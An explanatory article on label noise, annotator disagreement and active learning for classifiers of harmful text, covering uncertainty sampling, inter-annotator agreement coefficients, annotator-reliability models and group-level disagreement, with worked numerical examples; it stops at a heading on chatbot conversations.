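# Label noise and annotator disagreement in safety-relevant text classification, and their effect on active learning

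## What are label noise, annotator disagreement and active learning?

A text classifier is a program that learns to sort texts into classes from examples labelled by people. Label noise means that some of those labels are wrong by the task's standard. Annotator disagreement means that people gave the same text different labels, which can happen without anyone making a mistake. Active learning is a way to train a classifier with fewer labels. In each round of training, the current model selects the unlabelled texts that people label next. All three matter when building classifiers for harmful text, because people often disagree about what counts as harm, and labelling is slow, expensive and sometimes distressing.

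*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive language on Twitter, includes this tweet in slightly altered wording: "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Crowd-workers leaned towards "not offensive", with low agreement. If three annotators had to label it hateful, offensive or normal, each might pick a different class. A learner could then drop the tweet, wait for more labels until one class wins, or train on all three labels. The sensible choice depends on why the annotators differ, and three labels are too few to tell. For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab and had three annotators label each one with those same three classes. The three annotators all chose differently on 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

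Platforms use safety-relevant text classifiers to find personal attacks, harassment and hate speech in users' posts, and to spot messages that hint at self-harm so that someone can step in. Companies that run chatbots use them to screen both users' prompts, for instance for requests for help with a weapon, and the chatbot's replies. Typically the classifier gives each text a probability of being harmful, and the operator decides how high that probability must be before taking action.

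Harmful text is usually rare. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) point out in *Is More Data Better?* that this is true of online abuse, but that most abuse datasets do not reflect it. Rarity makes random sampling wasteful. If 5% of a pool is abusive, labeling 1,000 random examples yields about 50 of abuse and 950 of ordinary conversation, and the 50 are far more useful for training than the last few hundred of the 950.

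### The active learning loop

Active learning usually starts from a large pool of unlabelled texts, as Settles (2010) describes in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. The details below come from experiments by Kirk and colleagues.

1. **Seed set.** People label a handful of texts to get the model started. Kirk and colleagues used 20, picked with the help of keywords. Twenty texts drawn by chance from a pool with 5% abuse would contain one abusive text on average.
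2. **Training.** The developers train a classifier on the seed set.
3. **Scoring.** The classifier assigns class probabilities to every text left in the pool.
4. **Selection.** A rule ranks the pool by those probabilities and takes the texts at the top, here 50 per round.
5. **Labelling.** Annotators label the selected texts.
6. **Retraining.** The new labels join the old ones, the developers train the classifier again, and the loop goes back to scoring.

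In practice, the active learning loop often stops when the annotation budget runs out. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and got details of 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators. Of these projects, 39% stopped for this reason, and 30% stopped based on a test against held-out labels.

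A model can learn more from a fixed number of labels if it chooses which examples are labelled. Settles illustrates this with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, one per class. A simple model trained on 30 random points classified 70% of the rest correctly, but it reached 90% when trained on 30 points chosen because it was unsure of them. Most of the random points were far from the boundary between the clusters, so they gave little information about where it was. Choosing also helped on real text. In a task of separating posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 81%, against 73% with random selection. But people seldom mistake a post about baseball for one about hockey, and the argument for choosing texts near the boundary looks strongest when labels there are as good as labels elsewhere.

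### Three ways to measure uncertainty

The selection rule is most often uncertainty sampling, which was also the dominant choice in the projects that Romberg and colleagues surveyed. It has three common versions. In what follows, P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to class y on text x, ŷ₁ is the most probable class and ŷ₂ is the second most probable.

- Least confidence chooses the text with the largest value of 1 − P(ŷ₁ | x).
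- Margin chooses the text with the smallest value of P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x).
- Entropy chooses the text with the largest value of −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose the pool holds three texts, and the model assigns them probabilities of harm of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.52. For the second text, the top class has probability 0.70 and the other 0.30, so the least-confidence score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 and the margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The entropy, with base-2 logarithms, is 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737 = 0.88.

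| Probability of harm | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.999 |

All three rules pick the text with a probability of 0.52. With two classes they always pick the same text, as Settles notes, because each amounts to choosing the text whose probability is closest to one half.

With more than two classes, margin, entropy and least confidence can rank posts differently. Suppose one post has probabilities of 0.50 for hateful, 0.49 for offensive and 0.01 for normal, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin ranks the first post as more uncertain because its top two classes are closer (a gap of 0.01 against 0.10). Entropy and least confidence both rank the second as more uncertain, and its entropy is higher because the probability is spread over all three classes (1.57 bits against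 1.07). A team that uses margin will therefore send its annotators more posts that fall between two classes, which in a three-class hate speech task may well be hateful and offensive.

None of the formulas accounts for disagreement between people. A score of 0.52 can mean that the model has seen too few similar texts, in which case a label should help. It can also mean that people disagree about such texts, in which case one more label may settle very little.

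### Mistakes and differences of judgement

Annotators may have disagreed about the Fox News tweet because some skimmed past "(metaphorically)", which is a mistake, or because some read the word and still thought that joking about arson against a news channel goes too far, which is not. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors from human label variation by the reason for the label. Annotation errors have invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a slip of the mouse, and better training or a clearer interface can reduce them. Human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, comes from real ambiguity in the task or from people's differing views. Xu and colleagues hold that removing it is neither possible nor desirable.

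A finer breakdown comes from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who borrow from the way survey researchers treat unreliable answers. They model the label that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t as

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label and the other terms are sources of error. The term βⱼ is the difficulty of the text itself, and ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as a habit of reading everything as an insult. The last term covers momentary lapses from tiredness or distraction, which would lead the same person to answer differently tomorrow. This version assumes that each text has a single true label. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which the true label may differ between annotators, so two people can give different answers and both be right. The same pair of labels can therefore count as an error under one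 version and as legitimate variation under the other. Chew and colleagues found evidence for the model's components in data on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), a less emotive task than judging hate speech.

Label error and genuine disagreement are hard to tell apart in real data. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the three annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the HateXplain training set. (Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement after correcting for chance.) The dataset also records which words annotators highlighted to justify a label, which allows a partial test of whether careless reading caused the disagreement. If it did, annotators who chose different labels should tend to highlight different words. The researchers looked at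 posts where annotators had split between hateful and offensive. In 58.2% of the pairs with different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This counts against inattention as the main cause, but it does not show that any particular post is free of error. The researchers concede that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could still be one person misreading.

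Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, and then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Avoiding this circularity requires further evidence, such as the annotators' reasons.

### Kinds of label noise

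When a task does have a standard, such as a written policy defining what counts as a threat, some labels will be wrong by that standard. How much harm these errors do depends on which texts are mislabeled.

Under random noise every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the text. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why this is a fairly mild condition. Let R be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: it is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)R, or it is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − R). Together these come to

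η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as η is below one half, this grows with R, so on average the classifier that fits the noisy labels best also has the lowest true error. If 20% of labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error of 5% will disagree with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 15% will disagree with 29%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to six, so it takes more data to detect. In the bound that Diochnos gives, the number of labels that suffices for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is about 2.8 times the noise-free number at η = 0.2 and 25 times at η = 0.4. The bound applies to random samples of labelled texts, but active learning does not choose its texts at random.

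*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that hard or ambiguous inputs are more likely to get a wrong label, so random noise is also a poor description of human error. When these errors are concentrated near the boundary between classes, the noise is called difficulty-dependent. For example, annotators rarely mislabel a plain death threat or a recipe, but they often mislabel sarcasm.

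Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, each text x has its own error rate η(x), but no rate exceeds a fixed limit below one half. Noise can therefore depend on a text's difficulty and still be bounded, as long as the correct label remains more likely than the wrong one even on the hardest text.

The ceiling matters a lot for majority vote, in which several people label a text and the most common answer becomes its label. If three annotators err independently with probability η, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The vote cuts the error rate to 2.8% for an easy text with η = 0.1, but only to 35% at η = 0.4. If the text contains a coded slur that 70% of annotators fail to recognise, η is above the ceiling. The majority is then wrong 78% of the time, and adding more annotators raises the error rate further.

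A majority vote produces a hard label, a single class for each text. A soft label keeps the proportions of the votes. When two annotators answer hateful and one answers offensive, the hard label is hateful, and the soft label gives 0.67 to hateful, 0.33 to offensive and 0 to normal. The soft label suits human label variation because it records that a third of the annotators took another view, but if the third annotator merely misclicked, it records that error too. Soft labels also don't guarantee a better classifier. Muhumuza and colleagues trained the same language model once on each kind of label, and overall accuracy was 69.1% both times. However, accuracy compares each prediction with a single class, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the split between annotators.

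### What ordinary active learning takes for granted

The standard active learning loop does not account for label noise or annotator disagreement. Gruber and colleagues find that it usually makes at least one of three assumptions: each text has one true label, the annotator supplies that label without error, and every label costs the same. They add that the cost assumption is not strictly critical to the method.

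Label noise violates the assumption that the annotator never errs, but there is still a true label to recover. With human label variation, there is no single true label for even a perfect annotator to know. According to Gruber and colleagues, much of the earlier work on imperfect annotators accepts that annotators err but still assumes one true label, so it treats every difference between people as noise. The Fox News tweet also costs more to label than a recipe, because it takes longer to judge and a team that wants three opinions on it has to pay for all three. When Romberg and colleagues asked users of active learning what had got in their way, hard annotation cases ranked first and the involvement of several annotators second.

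The case for using active learning on harmful text rests on results like those of Kirk and colleagues (2022), who used models that were small even then. They built pools of 20,000 texts from two datasets, Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and tweets labelled for abuse, with 50%, 10% or 5% of the texts abusive. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. With least-confidence selection, a compact pre-trained language model needed between 170 and 300 labelled texts, depending on the pool, to reach 90% of the best score from training on all 20,000. An older type of classifier without pre-training needed 1,570 on one pool.

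The gain over random sampling was larger when abuse was rarer. On the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, uncertainty sampling needed 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling to reach the 90% mark. This seems to be because it kept selecting abusive texts, which made the labelled set more balanced, whereas random sampling left abuse as rare as it was in the pool. On the 5% pool, the model peaked at 0.855 with active learning and at most 2,000 labels, compared with 0.807 when it was trained on the whole pool.

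Kirk and colleagues used no annotators in these experiments. Instead, they hid labels that people had assigned years before and revealed each one when the model selected the text. Every text had one settled label, so the experiments did not test annotator error or disagreement. The researchers also merged the hateful and abusive tweets into a single class. In HateXplain, annotators differed only over hateful versus offensive on 42.6% of the disputed test posts, and a similar merger would remove those disputes from the data. Kirk and colleagues warn that the texts a model is least sure of may also take people longer to label and be harder on them.

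## How is disagreement between annotators measured?

Dataset papers usually report agreement as one number for the whole dataset, which indicates how much different people give the same labels when they follow the same instructions. Active learning chooses texts one at a time, so it also matters how much people disagree about a particular text. This disagreement requires different measures, and it is hard to estimate because each text usually gets only a few labels.

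### Agreement across a dataset

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 comments and flag the harmful ones. Both flag 30 of them. Each also flags 20 that the other lets through, and neither flags the remaining 930. Raw agreement is the share of comments on which they made the same choice:

Aₒ = (30 + 930) / 1,000 = 0.96

This agreement looks excellent, but most of it comes from comments that neither annotator would flag. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why raw agreement can't be compared between studies. First, schemes with fewer classes produce more agreement by chance. People who choose at random agree half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement is higher when one class is very common. If two people each flagged 5% of the comments at random, they would agree on 0.95² +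 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators, rescales raw agreement so that agreement by chance counts as zero:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own rate of flagging but assigned the flags at random. Both annotators here flag 50 comments in 1,000, so Aₑ is 0.905 and κ = 0.055 / 0.095 = 0.58, which means they reached 58% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses, Aₑ follows from an assumed model of how people would label if only chance made them agree, and many rival coefficients differ only in that model.

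Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. If text i has c labels, and nᵢₖ of them are for class k, agreement on that text is the share of pairs of labels that match:

Aᵢ = Σ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (c(c − 1))

A 2–1 vote gives 1/3, or about 0.33, because one of the three pairs of labels matches. The observed agreement, Aₒ, is the average of these values over all texts. The agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is the sum of the squared share of each class in everyone's pooled labels. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every text, a condition that fails when some annotators skip texts.

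Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps. Its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ, and Dₑ is the share of all possible label pairs in the dataset that differ. In the example, Dₒ is 0.04. Of the 2,000 labels, 100 are flags, so Dₑ = 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.095, and alpha is also 0.58.

Alpha also allows some disagreements to count for more than others. If annotators grade severity as 0 (none), 1 (mild) or 2 (severe), using the squared difference between grades makes a disagreement between "none" and "severe" count four times as much as one between "none" and "mild". Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. However, Artstein and Poesio point out that different distance functions give different alphas on the same labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among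 these measures, gives roughly the following conditions of use.

| Measure | Number of annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in its weighted form |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

James also describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators, unordered classes and no missing labels. That is roughly true only if both annotators use the classes at similar rates. If a lenient annotator flags 200 of 1,000 comments and a strict one flags those 200 and 400 more, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own flagging rate, and so treats some of the disagreement caused by their difference in strictness as expected, whereas alpha pools the rates. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled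 measures for judging whether a different set of annotators would reproduce the labels, since differences in strictness also make labels less reproducible. The gap between the two approaches shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

The example's kappa of 0.58 is "moderate" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. Computational linguists more often follow the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who suggested at least 0.8 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 a low standard. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of threshold as "little more than a black art". Kappa is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 comments, the example's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.7, which includes Krippendorff's lower threshold.

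### Why kappa falls when harm is rare

Kappa depends on how common harm is, even when the number of disagreements stays at 40. If both annotators flag the same 480 comments, each flags 20 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 480, raw agreement is still 0.96, but expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.92.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards kappa's dependence on the share of harmful comments as a defect. Two annotators who each correctly label 98% of harmful comments and 98% of harmless ones, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 96% of comments regardless of how many are harmful. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.92 when half the comments are harmful, 0.69 when 5% are, and 0.32 when 1% are.

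Artstein and Poesio think the drop is justified. They show that when one class is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's flagged comments that the other annotator also flags. In the example, that is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Annotators can reach high overall agreement by flagging almost nothing, so agreement on the rare class is the test of whether they can tell the classes apart. This explanation fits the 98% annotators. When 1% of comments are harmful, each of them flags about 30 in 1,000, and only about 10 of those are harmful. The other two-thirds are false alarms, which is a real problem if a classifier has to learn to recognize harm from these labels. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports a similar reply to Gwet from Kraemer and colleagues, who held that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the cases are nearly all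 alike.

Gwet's remedy, AC1, keeps the form of kappa and changes the chance term. Gwet assumes that annotators guess on some texts and know the answer on the rest, so that only guesses can produce agreement by chance. With two classes, a guess leads to agreement half the time. Nobody knows how often annotators guess, and Gwet approximates the probability that at least one of them does by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of comments they flag. This approximation is 1 if they flag half of everything and close to 0 if they flag almost nothing. Multiplying by one half gives the chance term γ:

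γ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 = (Aₒ − γ) / (1 − γ)

For K classes, the chance term becomes Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term never exceeds 0.5. In the original example, π is 0.05 and γ is 0.095, so AC1 is 0.96, while kappa is 0.58.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that γ is also the probability that two annotators *disagree* when they flag independently at the same rate. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. As a result, AC1 rises as a class gets rarer, while kappa falls, and AC1 can come close to 1 when the two sets of labels are unrelated. The last row of this table shows an extreme case, where each annotator flags 50 comments and they have none in common.

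| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 40 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 40 | 930 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

AC1 can be 0.89 even when two annotators never agree that a comment is harmful, which makes it hard to defend as a measure of reliability for harm labels. Vach and Gerke add that Landis and Koch's descriptive terms for kappa values don't carry over to AC1, because AC1 is usually larger than kappa, often by a lot. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use with its own scale.

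Kappa can still be uninformative. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks AI harms through social media commentary, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave the dominant answer every time. Expected and observed agreement are then equal whatever the other annotator does, so the zero reflects a lack of variation and doesn't measure skill. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, who recommend AC1 for small, skewed samples because it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did.

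Researchers often compromise by reporting several measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models used as safety annotators, reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because its labels are so skewed. For rare harm, kappa and alpha seem more relevant than AC1. The counts of who flagged what are more useful than any of these measures because readers can calculate all the coefficients from them. The counts also show how common harm was in the sample, which matters because agreement on a random sample may not hold for texts that a model has selected.

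### Disagreement on a single text

An agreement coefficient for a whole dataset can mask variation between items and between annotators, as Artstein shows in a later chapter on agreement. An alpha of 0.6 might mean mild disagreement on every text, or near-unanimity on most texts and an even split on a few.

The simplest measure for one text is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give it different labels. If a share pₖ of people would choose class k, this chance is 1 − Σ pₖ². For a text that splits people 70/30, this chance is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, lists this measure as Gini impurity among several ways to find the responses that annotators disagree about most.

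The other common measure is entropy, calculated as in uncertainty sampling but from annotators' labels instead of a model's probabilities. Unanimity gives 0 bits, an even split between two classes gives 1 bit, and a 70/30 split gives 0.88. Both measures ignore which classes are in dispute, so a split between hateful and offensive scores the same as an equally divided split between hateful and normal. The consequences for a moderator are different in the two cases.

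These formulas use the shares in the population of all possible annotators, but in practice each text has only three or five labels. Entropy calculated from so few labels is too low on average. If three people label the 70/30 text, they all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and the measured entropy is 0. They split 2–1 with probability 0.63, and the measured entropy is 0.92 bits. The average is 0.63 × 0.92 = 0.58 bits.

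| Labels per text | Average measured entropy of a 70/30 text (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.88 |

Averaging over thousands of texts doesn't remove this bias, because it always runs in the same direction. Entropies from datasets with different numbers of labels per text therefore can't be compared without a correction. Counting actual pairs of labels gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that two annotators differ. In the example, a 2–1 vote has probability 0.63 and two of its three pairs differ, so the estimate averages 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42, the correct value. Putting the observed shares into 1 − Σ pₖ² instead gives 0.28 on average, because that formula in effect also counts pairs that match an annotator with themselves.

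An estimate of disagreement can be correct on average but inaccurate for a single text. With three labels, a text that splits people 70/30 gets a unanimous vote more than a third of the time, and a text on which 95% of people agree gets a 2–1 vote about 14% of the time. Suppose a pool has 900 texts with 95% agreement and 100 that split people 70/30. With three labels per text, about 128 of the first group and 63 of the second would get split votes, so two-thirds of the texts with split votes would be ones on which nearly everyone agrees.

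One way to represent this uncertainty is to treat the split itself as unknown. Gruber and colleagues describe labels that are distributions over possible splits, and note that researchers have studied them less than hard or soft labels. A 2–1 vote for harmful gives a soft label of 0.67, which doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. If every split is equally plausible before the vote, the 95% range for the true share of people who would say harmful is about 0.19 to 0.93.

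### Comparing a prediction with people's answers

If the annotators' answers form a distribution, a classifier's prediction can be right or wrong by degrees. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between the two. Let P be the model's prediction, Q the annotators' answers and M the average of the two. With H for entropy,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no class. Some researchers report its square root, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which version each paper uses.

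Suppose a model gives a comment a 0.9 probability of harm, and three of five annotators call it harmful. Then P is (0.9, 0.1), Q is (0.6, 0.4) and M is (0.75, 0.25). The entropies are 0.469, 0.971 and 0.811, so the divergence is 0.811 − ½(0.469 + 0.971) = 0.091 bits.

Suppose another model gives the same comment a 0.3 probability of harm. Judged against the majority label, this prediction is wrong and 0.9 is right. But its divergence is lower, at 0.067, because although both predictions are 0.3 away from the annotators' 0.6, 0.3 is less extreme than 0.9. Which prediction is better depends on what the labels are for. If there is a standard and the two dissenters misapplied it, the model that predicted 0.9 did better.

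Small samples also inflate this divergence. A model that predicted a 70/30 split exactly would still score about 0.09 on average against three labels, instead of zero, because three labels can't form a 70/30 split.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The coefficients above give every annotator equal weight. Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their labels accordingly. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. Their model assumes that each text has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has a set of error rates, which describe how often they pick each class when the text is truly harmful and when it is truly harmless. The method estimates the true classes and the error rates without an answer key, by alternating between the two.

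1. Take a first guess at the true classes, such as the majority votes.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guess.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every text.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose 10% of comments are harmful. Two annotators each catch 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 20% of the rest, while a third catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%. Only the third flags a certain comment. The odds that it is harmful are

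(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.8) × (0.95 / 0.02) = 1.32

which is a probability of 57%. Majority vote would have labelled the comment harmless.

Hovy and colleagues built MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) in 2013 to account for careless crowd-workers. In their model, an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the text, for instance by always clicking "not offensive", and the method estimates how often each annotator ignores the text. Both approaches need enough labels from each annotator. In the Gab Hate Corpus of 27,665 social media posts, 18 annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, which is plenty, but an annotator who labels only twenty posts is much harder to assess.

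Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that Dawid and Skene's method and MACE both assume each text has one correct label. This assumption is reasonable when a written policy settles the answer and annotators depart from it through carelessness. When there is human label variation, it leads these methods to treat a minority view as a sign of low reliability. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. If the students outnumbered them, such a model would probably estimate that the community annotators made more errors, and would then give their labels less weight on every text, including those where they knew something the students did not.

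The standard models also assume that, given the true class, annotators err independently. When most of them miss a coded slur, they miss it for the same reason, but the model counts each of their labels as separate evidence that the comment is harmless.

### Disagreement between groups

If annotators from one background tend to agree with each other and differ from everyone else, averages over the whole pool will blur this. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a kappa-like coefficient for two separate sets of annotators. Every pair of labels takes one from each set:

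κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Here dₒ is the average disagreement between a label from one set and a label from the other on the same text, and dₑ is the average when the two labels can come from any texts. If each set contains one label per text and the labels are plain categories, this is Cohen's kappa.

The Group Association Index in *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's internal agreement (alpha, in the main results) by its agreement with everyone outside the group (κₓ). A value near 1 means that group membership makes little difference, and a value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

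They tried the index on DICES-350, in which 104 annotators each judged all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Latine women had an internal agreement of 0.238 and a cross-group agreement of 0.199, so their index was 1.20. Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with outsiders (0.134), for an index of 0.54, which suggests that the category groups together people with different views. Neither age nor gender on its own gave a significant result, but some combinations of gender and race did. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which uses the same index on safety ratings of generated images, found a similar pattern, with an index of 1.03 for Generation Z annotators as a whole and 1.38 for Black annotators of that generation.

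Labels from the same person or on the same conversation are not independent, so ordinary significance tests would be misleading here. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times, leaving the labels unchanged, and recalculated the index after each shuffle. They counted the real value as significant if only a small percentage of the shuffles gave a value as extreme.

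The index is a ratio, so it can be high even when both of its parts are low. In a second dataset, of social media posts, annotators over 50 from China and culturally related countries scored about 2.2, one of the highest values in the study. Their internal agreement was only 0.137, so they hardly shared a view, even though they differed from outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that better training would remove.

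### Why high agreement does not make labels safe to learn from

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) uses a simulation to show why the common practice of accepting data for training if kappa is above 0.8 doesn't work. In a simulation the true labels are known, whereas with real data one can only test a classifier against labels that people assigned, errors included.

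Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 examples with a single input feature and five possible classes of roughly equal size. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1, and repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and class. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000 examples, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

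In one set of runs, the simulated annotator made random errors. The network learned well even at very low kappas because the errors had no pattern to learn. It also scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were correct predictions on mislabeled items. Testing against the annotator's labels, as is usual, therefore understated the network's performance.

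In the other runs, the annotator overused the least common of the five classes. At low kappas, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same fault, so those predictions matched them, and the measured accuracy was higher than the true accuracy. When the feature was very strongly related to the class, this inflation appeared once kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it occurred at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with a weak one it could occur even above 0.8. The general pattern was the same with larger and smaller datasets, and with alpha in place of kappa.

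The simulation is simple, and Reidsma and Carletta note that real annotators make a mix of random and systematic errors. But systematic errors are easy to find in safety work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. On whether a reply kept appropriate boundaries, one expert scored 332 of 360 replies a 2, while another spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. They seem to have understood the criterion differently. According to the study, averaging such ratings gives a midpoint that reflects no expert's clinical judgement.

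Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement coefficients are poor predictors of how well a machine will learn, but they defend measuring agreement as a way to show that the labels capture something other people can observe. A classifier can learn an annotator's habits very successfully even if the labels do not. On this view, acceptable agreement is a minimum requirement, and the form of the disagreement needs separate study.

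Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the texts on which two annotators disagreed and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern, though finding no correlation doesn't prove that there is none. This test doesn't work with only two classes, because when two annotators disagree, each one's label determines the other's. If the classes are harmful and harmless, one can instead count how many of the disputed comments each annotator labeled harmful. Twenty each, as in the 1,000 comments above, gives no sign that one annotator is stricter, whereas 40 and 0 would. There can be a pattern even when the counts are equal. For example, one annotator may flag every comment that contains profanity and the other every sarcastic one, which someone would have to read the 40 comments to find out.

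## How much do annotators disagree about harmful text, and why?

Published estimates of how often two people disagree about harmful text range from about 6% to 69%. The estimates vary partly because the texts differ and partly because the questions, answer scales and instructions do, so figures from two datasets are comparable only if the annotators had similar tasks.

### Comments from social media and Wikipedia

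In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) calculated how often two annotators of the same comment chose different points on a five-point scale in two widely used datasets. The highest figure comes from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. About 8,000 people labelled it, according to van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Annotators rated each comment on several aspects of hate speech, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The other dataset has 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, nearly all with ten labels each, rated from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

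| Question | Average labels per comment | Probability that two annotators differ |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech: "dehumanize" | 3.35 | 0.69 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: "respect" | 3.35 | 0.52 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: "genocide" | 3.35 | 0.37 |
| Wikipedia: toxicity | 10 | 0.52 |

These figures overstate how much people would disagree on a yes/no question, because they count "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers. Suppose 40% of people strongly agree that a comment is dehumanising, 40% agree and 20% are neutral. Two people picked at random give different answers with probability 0.64. If both kinds of agreement count as "yes" and neutral counts as "no", the probability falls to 0.32. For a yes/no question, the probability is highest when opinion is evenly split, at 0.5.

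The three hate speech questions share a scale and a set of comments, so comparing them is safer. Annotators differed most on whether a comment dehumanises someone, which takes some interpretation. The figure for genocide may be low because calls for genocide are easy to recognise, or because they are rare, so most annotators chose the same end of the scale for most comments.

### Conversations with chatbots

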